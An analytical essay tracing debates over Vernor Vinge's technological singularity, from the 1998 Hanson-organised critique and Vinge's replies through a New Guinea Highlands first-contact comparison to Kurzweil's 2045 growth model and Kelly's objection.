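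In October 2026 the window has a little over four years left, and people disagree about whether the event has begun. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, quotes Sam Altman as saying in June 2025 that "the takeoff has started". Altman heads OpenAI, which builds these systems, so his word alone is weak evidence. Klainerman, a mathematician, replies that present systems improve parts of their own machinery under human direction. AlphaEvolve, for instance, proposes changes to algorithms, including some used to train its own underlying language model. Klainerman does not think this is close to a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence.

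The objection applies more to runaway improvement than to Vinge's forecast. Vinge's dates were for the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, and he counted people working closely enough with computers as one way to reach it. He expected self-sustaining improvement to follow. Klainerman also objects to the forecast of greater-than-human intelligence. He grants that many of the mathematical results OpenAI released in October 2026 are correct, but denies that proving theorems shows an ability to invent new concepts, and he asks what training objective could have led from Newton's mechanics to general relativity. This is a fair challenge to those who predict an explosion, though it does not prove that machines cannot invent new concepts. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, expects AI to propose new conjectures and insightful definitions within a few years. Klainerman calls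 that prediction irresponsible, but it can be checked, perhaps before the end of the period Vinge gave.

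## The 1998 debate over whether the future would be unknowable

Vinge's argument also requires that people cannot predict what superhuman minds will do to the world, whenever those minds arrive. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson asked critics to examine that claim because, he wrote in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, conversations about the singularity ranged so widely that they rarely examined any one topic for long. He invited 34 people to comment on the concept, and 13 did. Vinge replied to them. A two-week open discussion followed in September on the Extropians mailing list, a meeting place for people who hoped to transform human life through technology.

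Most of the critics were friendly. I. J. Good, who had proposed the intelligence explosion, was among those who did not take up the invitation. Hanson's *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion* (1998) mentions a limit of 1,500 words, so the comments were short. Vinge noticed that these critics most often doubted that superhumans would be unknowable, which was unusual because people in his earlier conversations had most often doubted that machines could reach the human level. The exchange is therefore a good test of the step from "cannot follow" to "cannot predict", but it does little to test whether superhuman machines are possible.

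### Bostrom on steering the outcome

The philosopher Nick Bostrom found three separate claims in Vinge's writing: Verticality, that technology will at some point advance extremely fast; Superintelligence, that people will create superhuman minds; and Unpredictability, that nobody can know what the world will be like afterwards. If the first two came true but the third did not, one could say that no singularity had happened, or that one had happened and Vinge had misdescribed it. Bostrom thought this choice was purely verbal, but he regretted that some people had made Unpredictability part of the definition of the singularity.

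He argued that strict Unpredictability would remove any reason to try to make the singularity go well, because nobody could anticipate how present actions would affect the world after it. Suppose a government can develop AI in either of two ways. If it has no idea which is more likely to turn out well, it has no reason to prefer either. If it has grounds to think that the first has a 51% chance of a good outcome and the second 49%, it has a reason to choose the first, even though it knows almost nothing about what that outcome would be like.

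This is a problem for Vinge, who wrote in his replies that a soft takeoff would be "ever so much safer" and that he hoped for one. Calling one path safer than another means predicting something about where each leads. Unpredictability could still be true, since steering might really be hopeless.

Bostrom also predicted that a superintelligence would spread into space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and that competing superintelligences would behave in some of the ways economists expect of rational agents. The prediction about space depends on an assumption about motives, namely that the machine would want more matter or energy than it could find at home. That assumption seems plausible for many goals.

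Bostrom's most ambitious argument was about values. He argued that people will create the superintelligences, or become them, and so can influence what they want. The superintelligences could then use advanced technology to make the world fit their wishes. Predicting the later world would therefore require working out what the most influential people will value when the first superintelligence appears. Bostrom thought there might be only a fairly small number of plausible sets of values, each of which would lead to an end state containing as much as possible of whatever its holders value. He called this idea the "track hypothesis".

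A forecaster who knew of five such tracks could prepare for all five without knowing which one the world would take. Bostrom admitted that even a forecaster who knew the right track might learn little from it. If the builders valued pleasure above everything, it could still be very hard to calculate which arrangement of matter would produce the most of it, and nobody today could imagine how living in that world would feel. He still thought people could predict useful things about the later world without understanding it from the inside.

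Bostrom's argument depends on builders giving machines the values they intend. He acknowledged that a serious mistake could give a machine other values, but he treated this as an exception. If such mistakes are common, knowing what the builders want is little help in predicting what the machine will do. Some builders might not try to choose a machine's values at all. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in his own comment, thought it dangerous to program an AI with arbitrary goals and wanted it to work out for itself what was worth pursuing. Someone who knew everything Yudkowsky valued could not have used Bostrom's method to predict what his machine would do.

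### Hanson's fog

Hanson objected that the comparison with goldfish assumes that minds stand on a single ladder and that none can understand a mind much higher up. He argued that the important distinction in theories of language, logic and computation is between narrow systems and general ones that can express a wide range of ideas. Goldfish fail to understand people because they seem incapable of any abstract thought. Since people can think abstractly, Hanson saw little reason to think that the concepts behind greater minds could not be explained to them.

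Hanson's appeal to computation makes it likely that people could understand the general nature of a greater mind, but it is much less clear whether they could understand its particular decisions in time to use the knowledge. A person with enough paper can in principle carry out any calculation a computer can. At one step a second, however, a million billion steps would take about 32 million years. A billion people who divided the work perfectly would need only twelve days, but each would see only a billionth of it. People can also follow instructions correctly without understanding what the result means.

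Partial understanding was enough for his conclusion, though. He saw no sharp horizon, only vision that fades into "a fog of possibilities, as usual", and he accepted that new kinds of minds might thicken the fog somewhat. To illustrate the effect on planning, suppose a forecast has a 90% chance of surviving each further year. It then has a 59% chance of holding for five years, 35% for ten and 12% for twenty, so foresight declines without ending suddenly at any date. But a planner who needs at least even odds can look only about six and a half years ahead. If the annual figure falls to 70%, that limit shrinks to just under two years. For anyone who needs a fixed level of confidence, thick fog therefore limits planning much as a sharp horizon would, though at a different distance for each person.

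That July, Hanson had answered a list member who likened people before the singularity to children trying to understand adults, and who concluded that they could say nothing meaningful. In *Re: Human Speculation on Posthuman Minds & Motives*, Hanson (1998) argued that the comparison supported the opposite conclusion, because children work full-time at understanding the adult world and nearly all succeed. But children succeed partly because their brains grow into adult brains. The comparison therefore supports Vinge's hope that people might keep up by raising their own intelligence, but it is less encouraging for anyone who stays as they are.

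### Whether to forecast at all

Some people on the list denied that even vague forecasts were possible. In a July thread titled *Re: The Singularity*, Dan Clemmensen argued that nobody could assign a probability to anything a superintelligence might choose to do, unless the laws of physics ruled it out. Hanson (1998) asked whether Clemmensen meant only that he had not yet thought of a way, noting that some people can work out the temperature of a black hole even though many cannot. Hanson also submitted a paper that derived mathematical predictions about behaviour after the singularity. Clemmensen (1998) found it well reasoned but objected that it began from "reasonable but unsupported assumptions" about how a superintelligence would be built and what would motivate it.

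Clemmensen had a point about the assumptions. But if they are reasonable, we should assign some probability to whatever follows from them, which he had said nobody could do.

In the same thread, Leitl (1998) called it dangerous to assume that people can forecast usefully across decades of dramatic growth, because the assumption gives a false impression of sensible planning. Sandberg had made the opposite complaint, that many discussions ended with the claim that nobody can predict anything about the world after the singularity, much as believers end theirs by invoking the will of God. He objected mainly to the idea of a "Transcension", in which people become something completely different and unknowable. Hanson used Sandberg's complaint to criticise Vinge's word "unknowable". He wrote that many of Vinge's admirers regularly rebuked people for analysing what might lie beyond the singularity,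 and asked Vinge to rebuke the admirers.

Leitl and Sandberg could both be right, since one person may trust forecasts too much while another gives up too early. Neither warning is evidence about whether prediction is possible. Still, Sandberg's warning matters because people who believe inquiry is futile will not do the work that might prove them wrong. Inquiry continued, and in 2009 Sandberg reported that, in the growth models he reviewed, even small increasing returns tend to produce radical growth, and that growth would probably become extremely rapid if minds could be copied.

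### Partial predictions from physics and from insects

The physicist Michael Nielsen took "predictable" to mean only that people do not give every possible future the same probability. Before the 1996 American presidential election, for example, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence made it very probable. Nielsen thought it ridiculous to claim that people could make no useful predictions of this kind about a world with dominant AI, though he expected their predictions to be much less reliable than before.

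Nielsen's standard is easy to meet, because equal probabilities depend on how one divides up the future. If the possibilities are that humanity survives or dies out, each gets a half. If survival is split into a future where people are in charge and one where they are not, extinction drops to a third. Anyone who claims complete ignorance still has to choose a division, and that choice expresses a view. So Nielsen's definition refutes the claim that the future is "completely unknowable", but a forecast can satisfy it and still be too weak to act on.

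He also pointed out that people can discover limits on future technology without knowing what that technology will be. Special relativity makes faster-than-light signalling very unlikely. In 1982 two groups of researchers found that quantum mechanics forbids any device that copies unknown quantum states, using only facts physicists had known since the 1920s. Computer scientists have proved that neither ordinary nor quantum computers can efficiently solve Succinct Circuit Value, the problem of finding a huge logic circuit's output from only a compressed description of the circuit.

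Vinge had once suggested that, after the singularity, any goal might be attainable if people could state it and measure success objectively, but he accepted that Nielsen had found clear goals that are not attainable. Such limits are among the safest forecasts, but most have little bearing on ordinary decisions. For example, a superintelligence that leaves Earth in 2030 cannot reach a star 100 light years away before 2130, but knowing this doesn't help a city decide whether to build a school. Even when a problem is proven to be hard in general, a machine may still be able to solve easier cases or find approximate answers. Nielsen admitted that his constraints were arguably not very interesting, and he was unsure how much anyone could say about future politics or economies.

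He also argued that a superintelligence might have no wish to control the things people care about. The physicist Richard Feynman never ran for president, and people and bacteria can each claim to dominate the Earth without competing for the same position. Where machines left people alone, human affairs would be as predictable as before. Vinge agreed that people and superhumans might live side by side, but he suspected that some "second and third rate superhumans" would remain in human territory even if the best ones left.

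A selection of fifteen posts from the September discussion, by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), opens with a defence of partial prediction by the programmer Hal Finney. Vinge's supporters liked to say that people would understand posthumans no better than insects understand people. Finney replied that insects probably understand nothing, so the fair question is whether an insect's simple built-in model of the world works when people are part of that world. It often does. A butterfly avoids large animals, including people with nets, and lice, fleas and cockroaches have long thrived around people. People might likewise draw simple, correct conclusions about posthumans even if they understood almost nothing of what posthumans think.

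This is a good argument for separating prediction from understanding, because the butterfly can predict without understanding. It is weaker as reassurance. Evolution fitted the butterfly's caution to large animals over millions of years, and it works on people because they are large animals too. It doesn't protect the butterfly from an insecticide, which resembles no earlier danger. People can prepare for a danger in advance, but they would have no long record of encounters with superhuman minds to reason from.

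### How quickly the world would change

Several critics thought the effects would be gradual even if superhuman minds appeared suddenly. The philosopher Max More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He argued that a very fast mind of human quality would still have to run experiments and wait for the results, and would need money and the cooperation of slower people and organisations. More noted that businesses had used computers for decades before clear productivity gains began to appear. He allowed that physical change could come faster if advanced nanotechnology and robotics arrived first.

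Some arithmetic supports More. Suppose thinking takes eight years of a ten-year project and physical trials take the other two. An infinitely fast thinker would cut the project to two years, so progress could speed up at most fivefold. But at that speed, a legislature that revises a law every two years would face what used to be ten years of progress between revisions. More's argument implies a limit on how fast progress can get, but it doesn't show that everyone could keep up. It also doesn't bear directly on Unpredictability, because a change spread over fifty years could still lead somewhere nobody foresaw.

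The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford said that a simple "resistive term", the mathematical equivalent of friction, can make any singularity non-singular. For example, a quantity x that starts at 1 and grows at the rate x² reaches infinity after one unit of time. If the rate is x² − 0.01x³ instead, x levels off at 100. If the unit of time is ten years, x reaches 10 after about 9.2 years and 50 only a year later. This much friction removes the infinity but leaves most of the abruptness. A much larger term would flatten the curve, but Benford did not estimate how large the term would be. Vinge replied that he would be interested to see what form the resistance took.

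Hanson questioned whether intelligence would explode. It would if each 1% improvement in an engineer's intelligence stayed equally hard as the engineer got smarter, but people usually make the easiest improvements first. Students learn how to learn, yet extra years of schooling eventually add less and less. Computers had made engineers more capable for decades without speeding up the improvement of chips, because the design work became harder too. Hanson also distinguished a higher level of output from a higher rate of growth. If an economy that grows by 3% a year becomes 10% more productive overnight, it stays 10% larger than it would have been, but that alone does not make it grow faster than 3% a year afterwards.

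Sandberg's own comment was about the chance that one small group would race ahead of everyone else. An early user of a powerful technology has an advantage in getting the next one, but trade, publication and imitation spread technology to others. As knowledge grows, each project also needs specialists from more fields, so a group must be above some minimum size to keep developing on its own. Sandberg guessed that this minimum lay somewhere between the population of a small nation and the whole world economy, which would make a single laboratory too small to race ahead alone.

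Sandberg's estimate was based on the specialists being people. In his reply, Vinge said one sign to watch for was that the most effective research organisations would no longer be crippled by shortages of scientists and engineers. If machines could fill those posts, Sandberg's minimum number of people might fall a long way, weakening the protection he described.

### What Vinge conceded

In his replies, Vinge reduced his position to two claims: that creating superhuman intelligence is plausible if technical progress continues for another few years, and that its existence would bring progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. He told Hanson that he had no "killer argument" against the view that a mind of human quality could understand higher ones in some general way, perhaps slowly, but he still thought the milder claim very credible.

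This was a larger retreat than it looks. "Less understandable" means that people will be less able to follow what happens, which was never in dispute. Someone could therefore accept Vinge's milder claim and still deny that the future will be harder to predict. He also called that future "less knowable", so he may not have meant to concede so much, but he offered no proof that people who understand less will also be less able to predict.

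His intuition still favoured the stronger claim, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a "more level-headed view" increasingly plausible. On this view, the self-aware part of a superhuman might be no deeper than a person, with vast amounts of processing beneath it, much as people rely on mental work they are unaware of. Such a creature would resemble a human with extraordinarily good intuition. People might then recognise its goals and explanations but be unable to check where its best ideas came from.

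On 7 September, Hanson conceded in return that Vinge had mostly convinced him "unknowable" was not meant literally, and that the milder wording was hard to object to. He also granted that later minds might think in radically different ways. He now thought the central issue was timing, since most thoughtful people would accept that the world could become unimaginable over a billion years, but Vinge was suggesting that the same change could happen within a few years of the first superhuman AIs.

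Hanson could find only one reason for this in Vinge's writing, an analogy with evolution in which faster simulation brings faster progress. He objected that economic growth had sped up greatly over the past hundred thousand years without any increase in the speed of human brains, and that computers had become enormously faster during the twentieth century without much effect on growth. Finney answered that computers might still have been too small a part of the world's total thinking power to matter, and that they could come to dominate it within decades. Hanson replied that this might mean a doubling every two years, which he was not sure was fast enough for Vinge's scenario. Even if it was not, doubling at that rate would produce a 32-fold increase in a decade, enough to upset most plans.

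On 16 September Vinge repeated his two claims and added that they did not specify what the later world would be like. For planning, he listed three broad scenarios:

- The singularity does not happen, or nobody can recognise it.
- It comes as a hard takeoff.
- It comes as a soft takeoff.

The list is useful because it mostly sorts futures by speed, and people can work out what they would do with five years' warning, or with none, without picturing a superhuman mind. Vinge attached no probabilities or plans to it. He did rank some more specific possibilities, though he called it foolish to bet. His first was a very hard takeoff arising from networks of many small processors, the kind of transition that leaves the least time to act. His second was no singularity at all, because people fail to manage complex software. He also wrote that, in a soft takeoff, speculating about superhumans would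 be "a matter of life and death", which makes sense only if such speculation can sometimes be right.

Hanson's answer began "O.K. Uncle". He wrote that he had tried to focus the discussion on one analysis, but that by "singularity" Vinge now seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhuman minds. On that reading, Vinge's dramatic opinions about speed were not part of the concept, and Hanson thought he was unwilling to defend them. That is a little harsh, since Vinge had offered his analogy with evolution and had never hidden that it was an analogy. But in the published selection Vinge did not directly answer Hanson's two problems with the analogy, and the dispute about speed remained unresolved.

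Nobody had a way to settle the dispute about prediction either. Yudkowsky posted a parody in the style of the King James Bible, in which every expert sees the singularity in terms of his own profession and trusts his field above the rest. Mitchell Porter, another of the thirteen, announced that he had listed the possibilities and flipped a coin to discover what would really happen.

Vinge proposed a way to check in advance whether the singularity was coming, though not what lay beyond it. He imagined an analyst in 2050 explaining why it never happened and offered one possible reason, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", the idea that the effectiveness of software might grow only with the logarithm of hardware power. A millionfold improvement in hardware, about twenty doublings, would then improve software by only about twenty equal steps. He did not claim that this rule was true, but if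 it was, he expected programming to remain deterministic engineering. If the singularity was on its way, he expected the most powerful systems to become less deterministic within ten or fifteen years, so that people would describe them in biological terms. Engineers now train the leading AI systems instead of writing their behaviour line by line, which fits the sign he named, but he had labelled the idea "more-than-usually-errant speculation".

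## For whom the change would be abrupt, 1982 to 1998

Hanson and Vinge argued in 1998 about how fast progress would become, but a speed that overwhelms one person may be manageable for another. Vinge had met this objection in 1982, when he used the word "singularity" on a panel at an AI conference at Carnegie Mellon University and met Hans Moravec there. Vinge told Orban in 2008 that Moravec agreed with everything he said except the word. Moravec thought that anyone taking part would find the transition smooth and intelligible. "I intend to ride that curve," he said, and he expected to understand what was going on quite clearly. Vinge was recalling the conversation 26 years later, so the wording may not be exact.

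Moravec accepted that change would be rapid and that there would be superhuman minds, but he denied that the change would be abrupt for everybody. A passenger on a fast train can see into the windows of another train running alongside, while somebody on the platform sees both as a blur. Similarly, the change would seem gradual only to people who were already keeping pace with it. Orban remarked to Vinge that people can adapt only so far, so keeping pace gets harder as change speeds up. A person's own abilities would have to grow about as fast as the technology, and in 1982 nothing could make them do so.

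### Horizons that move with the observer

Alexander Chislenko, another of Hanson's thirteen critics, preferred "Concept Horizon" to "singularity". His term implies an observer, allows people to reach the horizon at many different points, and suggests that it keeps moving away. He pointed out that every prediction involves somebody estimating particular quantities a certain time ahead. People had watched the growth of population until it slowed down, and then the growth of energy use until that slowed down too. Next came expansion into space, but they turned to computers before it had time to slow. Chislenko had once worked out with his son how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if he doubled his height every five years. (For a child one metre tall, it would take about twelve.)

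Chislenko thought most people had already passed their horizon, because they had no useful model of how civilisation was developing and had never tried to form one. To them, a future full of smarter people and machines would look about as confusing as the present. If he was right, losing track of technology does not by itself ruin people's plans, since these people still hold jobs and save for retirement. But they can do so partly because others keep track. A patient who knows no chemistry can take a new drug safely if a pharmacist understands it. Chislenko expected research organisations to model the whole system increasingly well even as unaided individuals fell behind, which would let individuals keep relying on others' understanding.

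Damien Sullivan, also one of the thirteen, thought a singularity might be largely a matter of perspective. Progress looks bewildering to anyone who imagines watching it while standing still, and his extreme example was a chimpanzee whose species early humans drive to extinction. But he took the singularity to mean that even the people causing the change, who constantly revise their picture of the world, would lose track of it, which he found unsupported and implausible. He thought everyone else could probably keep up too, though perhaps only with far better schooling than he had received.

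Sullivan gave some evidence against his own view in a post included in Finney and colleagues' selection. He had heard that no single person can fully understand a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel. The people who cause a change can therefore lose track of it as a whole, even if each of them understands a part. Sullivan concluded instead that companies already think on a superhuman scale and that in this sense the singularity had happened. He added that if people dissolved into a soup of thinking abilities, no novelist could write about the result, while an economist might notice only a modest rise in national output. Whether there is a break can thus depend on what an observer measures as well as how much they understand.

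Michael Lorrey, a member of the mailing list, went furthest, arguing that the singularity is the limit of anyone's vision of the future and retreats as people become more intelligent, so nobody ever reaches it. He thought groups at different levels might still become incomprehensible to one another, in an extreme generation gap that depended on software versions instead of age. Lorrey supposed that his internet circle already seemed superhuman to some people, whom he called "savages". The writer Damien Broderick replied that this was undoubtedly why outsiders used such worshipful terms as "geek" and "nerd". The joke is a fair objection, because people who cannot follow a group's technology may still think little of the group.

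Lorrey's horizon retreats only if foresight improves quickly enough. Suppose somebody can work out the consequences of three doublings of a technology. If it doubles every two years, that person can see six years ahead. If the doubling time falls to six months, they can see only eighteen months ahead, and seeing six years ahead would require working out twelve doublings. Lorrey assumed that rising intelligence would make up the difference but gave no reason why it should increase as fast as the pace of technological change.

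### Vinge's identity reply

Vinge answered on 19 September 1998. He agreed that a person who became greater than human would more properly regard the singularity as a horizon, but he gave two reasons for keeping his own term, "singularity". First, the change would very likely be as great as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human, whereas "horizon" reminded him of earlier technological changes, which people had absorbed through the ordinary flexibility of their minds. He conceded that augmented participants might adapt easily even to the larger change, so this reason applies mainly to everyone else.

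Vinge's second reason was new: he doubted that somebody who became superhuman would still be the same person, as a traveller is after crossing a horizon. He compared the change to a four-cell embryo growing into a child. He thought such a change too large for "horizon" to describe, even if one could say that the embryo had merely been enhanced. He also imagined computer networks in which some of the constantly shifting processes were as powerful as a human mind. Identity would become so strange there that he found it hard to see "us" just moving along to better things.

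The embryo is a poor comparison in one respect, because it has no memories or plans to lose, whereas someone who gained new abilities over ten years could remember how the change began and what it was for. The networks raise a harder problem. Suppose a woman runs as three copies of herself, and one of them merges with a copy of her neighbour. If the other two copies understand the new world and the merged one does not, there is no single answer to whether she kept up. Moravec expected matters to be clear "to me", which assumes that he would still be one person.

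Chislenko had seen this difficulty. He wrote that changing something beyond recognition, even by improving it, looks much like destroying it, and he called this "death forward". His remedy was to think of oneself as a process rather than a fixed thing. That may remove some of the fear, but anyone making plans still needs to know whether their later self will share their aims. If each year of enhancement preserved 95% of a person's aims, every year would feel smooth, but only about 8% of the original aims would be left after fifty years.

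On these figures, Moravec and Vinge could both be right. Vinge's reply makes the claim that "we" can follow less reassuring, but it does not show that the change is abrupt for participants, because nobody on the curve ever experiences a jump. Whatever can follow would develop from us by small steps, and a person today might reasonably care about it as much as about a descendant or as little as about a stranger.

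### People who stay as they are

Some people will be unable to change themselves in this way, and others will refuse. Gregory Benford expected most of humanity to take no part in a singularity. If a small group went beyond view, he thought, the rest would barely be aware of it, and the group would still have to deal with them to command physical power. If so, those left behind would experience no break, because the change would not reach them or disrupt their plans. Vinge told Orban that one part of society might absorb immense changes and move away from the rest, which he found unsettling but not necessarily disastrous. He guessed that people who were getting smarter would be more benign than most elites of the past.

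Finney used the term "social shear" for the tension between people pushing forward, others hanging back and others trying to hold society together. Hanson replied that economic growth had long been like this, because there had always been more ideas than society could absorb.

The size of the gap depends on how far behind the followers are and how quickly the leaders move. If one group follows another along the same exponential curve, L years behind, the leaders are ahead by a factor of 2^(L/D), where D is the doubling time in years. With a ten-year lag and a five-year doubling time, they stay four times ahead. If the doubling time falls to one year and the lag doesn't change, they are 1,024 times ahead. Sandberg pointed out in 1998 that the lag may shrink too. In the 1980s, when almost nobody but the rich had a mobile phone, Swedes nicknamed it the "yuppie's teddy bear", but a sizeable share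 of Swedes owned one by the time he wrote. With a one-year doubling time and a lag of two years, the leaders would again be only four times ahead.

### The New Guinea Highlands from 1930

Sullivan also mentioned isolated hunter-gatherers meeting an industrial society as a case of people whom progress overtakes while they stand still. The best-documented meeting of roughly this kind took place in the Highlands of New Guinea, although the people there were farmers. More than a million people lived there, in several hundred ethnic groups, and they had farmed the valleys for over nine thousand years, according to Marcus Colchester in World Rainforest Movement's *First contact in Papua New Guinea*. Australian officials, who governed the territory under a League of Nations mandate, believed that the mountainous interior was almost empty. The gold prospectors Michael Leahy and Michael Dwyer met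 the people of the Goroka Valley on 7 November 1930, according to Munster (1986) in *A History of Contact and Change in the Goroka Valley*. One group in the eastern Highlands had apparently met a Lutheran missionary a few years earlier, according to Penn Museum's *The Kafe*.

Contact came at the end of a gradual process for Europeans, but it was sudden for the Highlanders, who had seen none of that process. *An Epic Journey* (Willis, 1969) reports that Europeans took almost three-quarters of a century to explore eastern New Guinea. *First Contact* (mindstalk, 2016), a blogger's notes on a book about the expeditions, reports that shells from the coast had reached the Highlanders through trade, but the news that white people had lived there for fifty years had not. One Highlander, Gerigl Gande, recalled believing that nobody existed apart from his own people and their enemies.

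Much of what is known about the Highlanders' reactions comes from the film-makers Bob Connolly and Robin Anderson, who made the documentary *First Contact* in 1983 and published a book of the same name in 1987. According to Australian Screen's *First Contact*, the film combines footage that Leahy shot in the early 1930s with interviews recorded fifty years later. Most of the surviving Highlanders had been children or teenagers at the time of the original footage. *Watching first contact* (2010) adds that the film-makers showed the old footage to witnesses and describes the result as a kind of re-enactment. These witnesses are probably reliable when they say they were frightened, but less reliable about how many weeks a belief lasted.

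Most Highlanders explained the newcomers with ideas they already had, taking them for dead relatives who had returned or for beings from the sky. Gopu Ataiamelahu, from a village near Goroka, remembered wondering whether the strangers had come to kill everyone and deciding that nobody must touch them. When the Leahys played a gramophone, people thought their ancestors were inside it and danced with them, according to the National Film and Sound Archive's *First Contact gramophone*. Although these beliefs were wrong, people used them to decide how to behave. People also tested what they saw. The Los Angeles Times' *Voices of Ancestors Sing Across Time* describes an old man rubbing a visitor's white leg to see whether it was painted.

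According to mindstalk's summary, which gives no figure, the Highlanders took "a while" to decide that the newcomers were human. They were much quicker to take advantage of the newcomers' wealth and to judge the danger, so they responded to the change before they understood it. Many communities tried to keep the newcomers from moving on to their rivals, which made sense whether the shells and steel axes came from men or from spirits.

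Some of the responses failed badly. Near Mount Hagen in 1933, people snatched goods from the expedition's carriers and the newcomers opened fire, killing three men. Ndika Nikints, who was there, said that people thought lightning was eating them. In June 1934 the people of Tole planned for their chief, Pingeta, to kill the first white man and for everyone else to then kill the rest of the party. The National's *When white men came to Wabag* reports that Pingeta was the first to die and that the Leahys left nine villagers dead. The plan might have worked against men with spears, and a mistake about what rifles could do is enough to explain its failure without supposing that the newcomers had mysterious minds.

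Young people learned quickest. By February 1934, little more than three years after the first meeting, three local boys had travelled with the Leahys on prospecting trips. Others went to mission or government schools in the 1930s or became interpreters. Munster, who trained teachers in Goroka, was visiting village schools on the day of the 1969 moon landing and found staff and pupils crowded round a radio. He reckoned the valley had passed from a traditional to a modern society in less than forty years. His thesis includes a 1974 photograph of Gopie Ataiamelaho with his grandsons; Gopie is very probably the man who had wondered whether the strangers meant the end of everyone.

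Highlanders learned about the new world without gaining control over it. Australian officials decided who could enter the Highlands, and police and missionaries settled there. In a 1936 editorial, the *Rabaul Times* complained that New Guineans made poor employees because they owned land and did not fear dismissal. The administration and the coastal colonists introduced poll taxes payable only in Australian money, which pushed people to earn wages. In 1943 the Allied armies conscripted men of the Goroka Valley as carriers and labourers and obliged whole communities to grow food. Japanese aircraft attacked people near the airfields, and the troops brought an epidemic of dysentery. The war also almost ended tribal fighting and left an airstrip and new crops, on which people in the valley later built a cash economy.

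A child of ten at the first meeting was 55 when Papua New Guinea became independent in 1975. Even then, some Highlanders were reluctant because they feared domination by people from the coast, who had known the colonists for half a century longer. People can therefore come to understand a technological change within a generation but remain disadvantaged for much longer by having met it late. This history gives little support to Vinge's hope for a benign elite. Benford was right that the newcomers would have to deal with everyone else, since the expeditions depended on local food, but they still took control.

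Refusing to change protects people only while those with more power are willing to leave them alone. *A Measure of Violence* describes the Ankave-Anga, who still kept their initiations and food taboos some fifty years after they first met Australian patrols. They lived a day and a half's walk from a centre with computers and coffee buyers. The Etoro tried to avoid all contact because they feared that accepting gifts from spirits would destroy the world, but a different patrol reached them later in the 1930s, and one Etoro was shot dead.

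The most serious flaw in the comparison with a singularity is that the newcomers were human. Highland children could learn the newcomers' language, attend their schools and eventually do their jobs, because the two groups had the same kind of mind despite their different tools and knowledge. Vinge and Hanson had disagreed about whether people could learn from superhuman minds in the same way. The newcomers also needed food and labour, which the Highlanders could trade, whereas advanced machines might need nothing that people could offer.

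The newcomers' technology also changed slowly enough for people to learn it. A child who started school in 1937 could spend ten years on reading, arithmetic and English and find all three still useful afterwards. If the leading technology changed completely every two years, that child would finish school five changes behind. The comparison is too gloomy in another respect, because the Highlanders had no warning, while people who expect superhuman machines can argue about them beforehand and try to influence how they are built.

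## Kurzweil's smooth curve and his critics, 2001 to 2006

Moravec had told Vinge that anyone who kept pace with the curve of rising intelligence would see no break in it. Ray Kurzweil made this dependence on the observer part of his definition. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he wrote that the singularity begins when technical progress becomes so fast that unenhanced human intelligence is "unable to follow it". He set the date at 2045. In the chapter kept by the Kurzweil Library, he adds that mathematically there will be "no discontinuity, no rupture", because growth rates will stay finite.

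Kurzweil had two observers in mind. A person today, looking ahead with today's understanding, sees a break in the future, while an unenhanced person in 2045 would live through one. The difference matters because the first break, like Chislenko's horizon, may move away as people learn more.

Kurzweil thought people could reason about life after the singularity even if they had lost track of the change, just as physicists draw conclusions about the inside of black holes without going there. He also compared technology to a gas. Nobody can predict the path of one molecule, but the properties of the whole gas are very predictable. Likewise, he thought the total power of information technology followed a reliable trend, even though nobody can say which company will succeed. This trend would help a government estimate how much computing there will be in ten years, but it would be less useful to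 an engineer who wants to know whether her employer will still exist.

### How Kurzweil reached 2045

Kurzweil set out his model in *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (2002), an exchange with one of Hanson's critics from 1998. Let V be the computing power that a dollar buys and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumed that power is proportional to knowledge, and that computers add to knowledge in proportion to their power:

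V = aW and dW/dt = bV.

Together these give dW/dt = abW, which is exponential growth. But spending on computers also rises exponentially, so the growth rate itself keeps rising. Kurzweil called the result a double exponential, and fitted this curve to twentieth-century data:

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11).

The table applies the curve to somebody who revises their plans every two years.

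| Year | Doubling time | Growth over the next 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 27 months | 1.9 times |
| 2000 | 14 months | 3.2 times |
| 2045 | 8 months | 7.5 times |

A 7.5-fold step is large, but anyone who revised their plans every three and a half years already faced one around 2000. The speed of computing therefore doesn't explain why 2045 should be a break.

Kurzweil's date for the singularity, 2045, depends on a chosen level of computing power. He expected the machine intelligence created that year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. The figure seems to come from simple arithmetic. The world spent about a trillion dollars a year on computing, or a billion times $1,000, and he expected $1,000 to buy the power of all human brains by the late 2040s. The exact threshold makes little difference, since one a thousand times lower would move the date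 only about seven years earlier. But he gave no reason why people should lose track of change at that level of computing power rather than another.

Kurzweil did give a reason why people should eventually lose track of the change. Machines that can read and rewrite their own designs would improve themselves in ever shorter cycles. He answered the objection that progress cannot outrun the people who produce it by saying that machines would take over the work. If scientists thought a million times faster, an hour would bring a century of progress. But a fast thinker may still have to wait for experiments, as More had argued in 1998.

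Kurzweil also expected a gap between human-level machines, which he predicted by 2029, and the singularity. When Yudkowsky asked him about it during *Singularity Chat with Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil* (2002), Kurzweil answered that the machines would still have to multiply, improve and combine with other technologies. On this timetable, people would have about sixteen years to respond.

Even the claim that growth stays finite depends on a delicate assumption. Moravec had pointed out to Kurzweil in 1999 that inventions often multiply one another's effects, so power might grow faster than knowledge. Suppose knowledge, W, starts at 1 and grows at the rate W^p. If p is exactly 1, growth is exponential, but if p is 1.1, knowledge becomes infinite after ten units of time. After one unit, knowledge has grown 2.7-fold in the first case and 2.9-fold in the second, a difference that would be hard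 to detect in real data. After five, it has grown 148-fold and 1,024-fold. Kurzweil accepted that a subtle difference in assumptions separates what More called a "surge" from a true singularity, and he assumed that growth would stop just short of infinity.

### Kelly's objection

Kevin Kelly, who writes the blog The Technium, argued in *The Singularity Is Always Near* that the singularity always seems close and never arrives, because the steep part of the curve is an illusion. On a linear chart, an exponential seems to turn vertical near the right-hand edge, wherever the chart ends. If a quantity doubles every year, a chart that ends at year 30 shows a dramatic rise in the last few years. On a chart that ends at year 40, that rise is invisible because the value at year 30 is only about a thousandth of the final height.

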